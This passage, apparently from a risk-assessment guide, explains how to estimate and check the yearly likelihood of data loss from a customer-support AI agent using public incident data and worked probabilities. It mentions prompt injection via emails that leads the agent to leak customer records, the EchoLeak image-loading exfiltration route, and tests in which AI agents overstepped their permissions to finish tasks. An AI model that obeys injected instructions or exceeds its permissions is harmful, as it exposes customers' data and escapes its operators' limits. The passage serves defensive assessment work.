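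Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or software act on, has the widest gap in the list between the two rankings. Practitioners put it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh overall. For the support agent, this category would include a reply that mixes up two customers without any attack, which the 14.9% still leaves out. The incident data is probably more useful here than in the dispute over first place, because it points to a kind of failure that many assessors don't look for.

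OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually deceive the model and to limit what the model can do when that happens. This advice doesn't depend on who is right about the ranking. EchoLeak supports it, since a browser that blocked data from being sent to the attacker would have stopped the automatic theft whatever the model did.

### Missing attempts and missing losses

To estimate likelihood from the number of incidents, an assessor needs to know how many attempts there were and how many applications were exposed to them. Public reports rarely give either number. A rise in incidents can simply mean that more companies have installed agents.

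Many losses also go unrecorded. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into by July, and neither had noticed. Cloudflare found out from its suppliers. In both cases, the victims learned of the break-in only because another company investigated and told them. When a dishonest employee works alone, there is no such company to alert the victim, so published incidents probably over-represent attacks that pass through large suppliers.

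A company also can't learn from incidents what would happen without a safeguard that has worked so far. If the support agent's filter blocks every stolen record for three years, the company's incident log will contain no prompt injection. A manager might conclude that the filter is unnecessary and remove it, which would raise the email route's yearly likelihood to 87%.

### Checking the support agent's estimate

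Despite these gaps, a company can use incidents to check a combined estimate, most easily for missing routes. The assessor takes each published incident, works out what the equivalent would be in the company's own application, and looks for it in the estimate. The Drift thefts show that the supplier is missing. Anthropic's tests suggest adding an entry for an agent that oversteps its permissions to finish a task, with no attacker involved. EchoLeak suggests a narrower check of how staff read the agent's logs. If a reviewer's browser loads images automatically, opening a reply that the filter has blocked could still leak data.

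A second check compares the estimated mix of routes with recorded incidents. The estimate for the support agent is 0.10 losses a year by email, 0.04 through software and 0.02 through insiders, so injected emails account for about 62% of expected losses. In OWASP's collection, prompt injection accounts for at most 9% of classified incidents. The two figures measure different things, and an agent that reads strangers' emails should be more exposed than the average application, but the gap is a reason to recheck the inputs. The 1% attack success rate was a cautious upper bound, while the estimates for the other two routes were averages. With Laplace's figure of 0.33%, the email share falls to 36%.

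The company can't tell from its own loss record whether 14.9% a year is right. The chance of five years without a loss is 45% if the true figure is 14.9% and 77% if it is 5%, so five such years are only weak evidence for the lower figure. They are stronger evidence against a very high figure such as 40%, where the chance would be 8%.

A group of similar companies could learn more by pooling their records. Among 100 companies with the same 14.9% estimate, about 15 should have a loss in an average year, and the number should usually be between 8 and 22 if the losses are independent. Thirty companies with losses in one year would suggest that the estimate is too low or that the losses share a cause, such as a common supplier.

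Fewer reported losses than predicted are harder to interpret, because companies may not notice or report every loss. Suppose 200 companies report six losses that came through email in a year, while the estimate predicts 20. If companies notice and report half of their losses, the real number is 12, and the yearly likelihood per company should fall from 9.5% to 5.8%. If they report only a quarter, the real number is 24, and the likelihood should rise to 11.3%. So the same six reports can lower or raise the estimate, depending on the reporting rate, which somebody has to measure or guess.

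A single company may learn the most from attacks that its safeguards stop, because these are more frequent than losses. With 200 injected emails a year and a 1% success rate, the model should write about two harmful replies a year, and the filter should block nearly all of them. If the filter blocks 20 in the first year, the company has either many more attackers or a much weaker model than it assumed. Provided the filter still misses only 5%, the company would know before any loss that the yearly likelihood for the email route is about 65% instead of 9.5%.

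A low number of blocked replies can mean that few replies contain customer records, or that the filter is missing the ones that do. The company can check by regularly sending test replies with made-up customer records through the filter and counting how many get past it.
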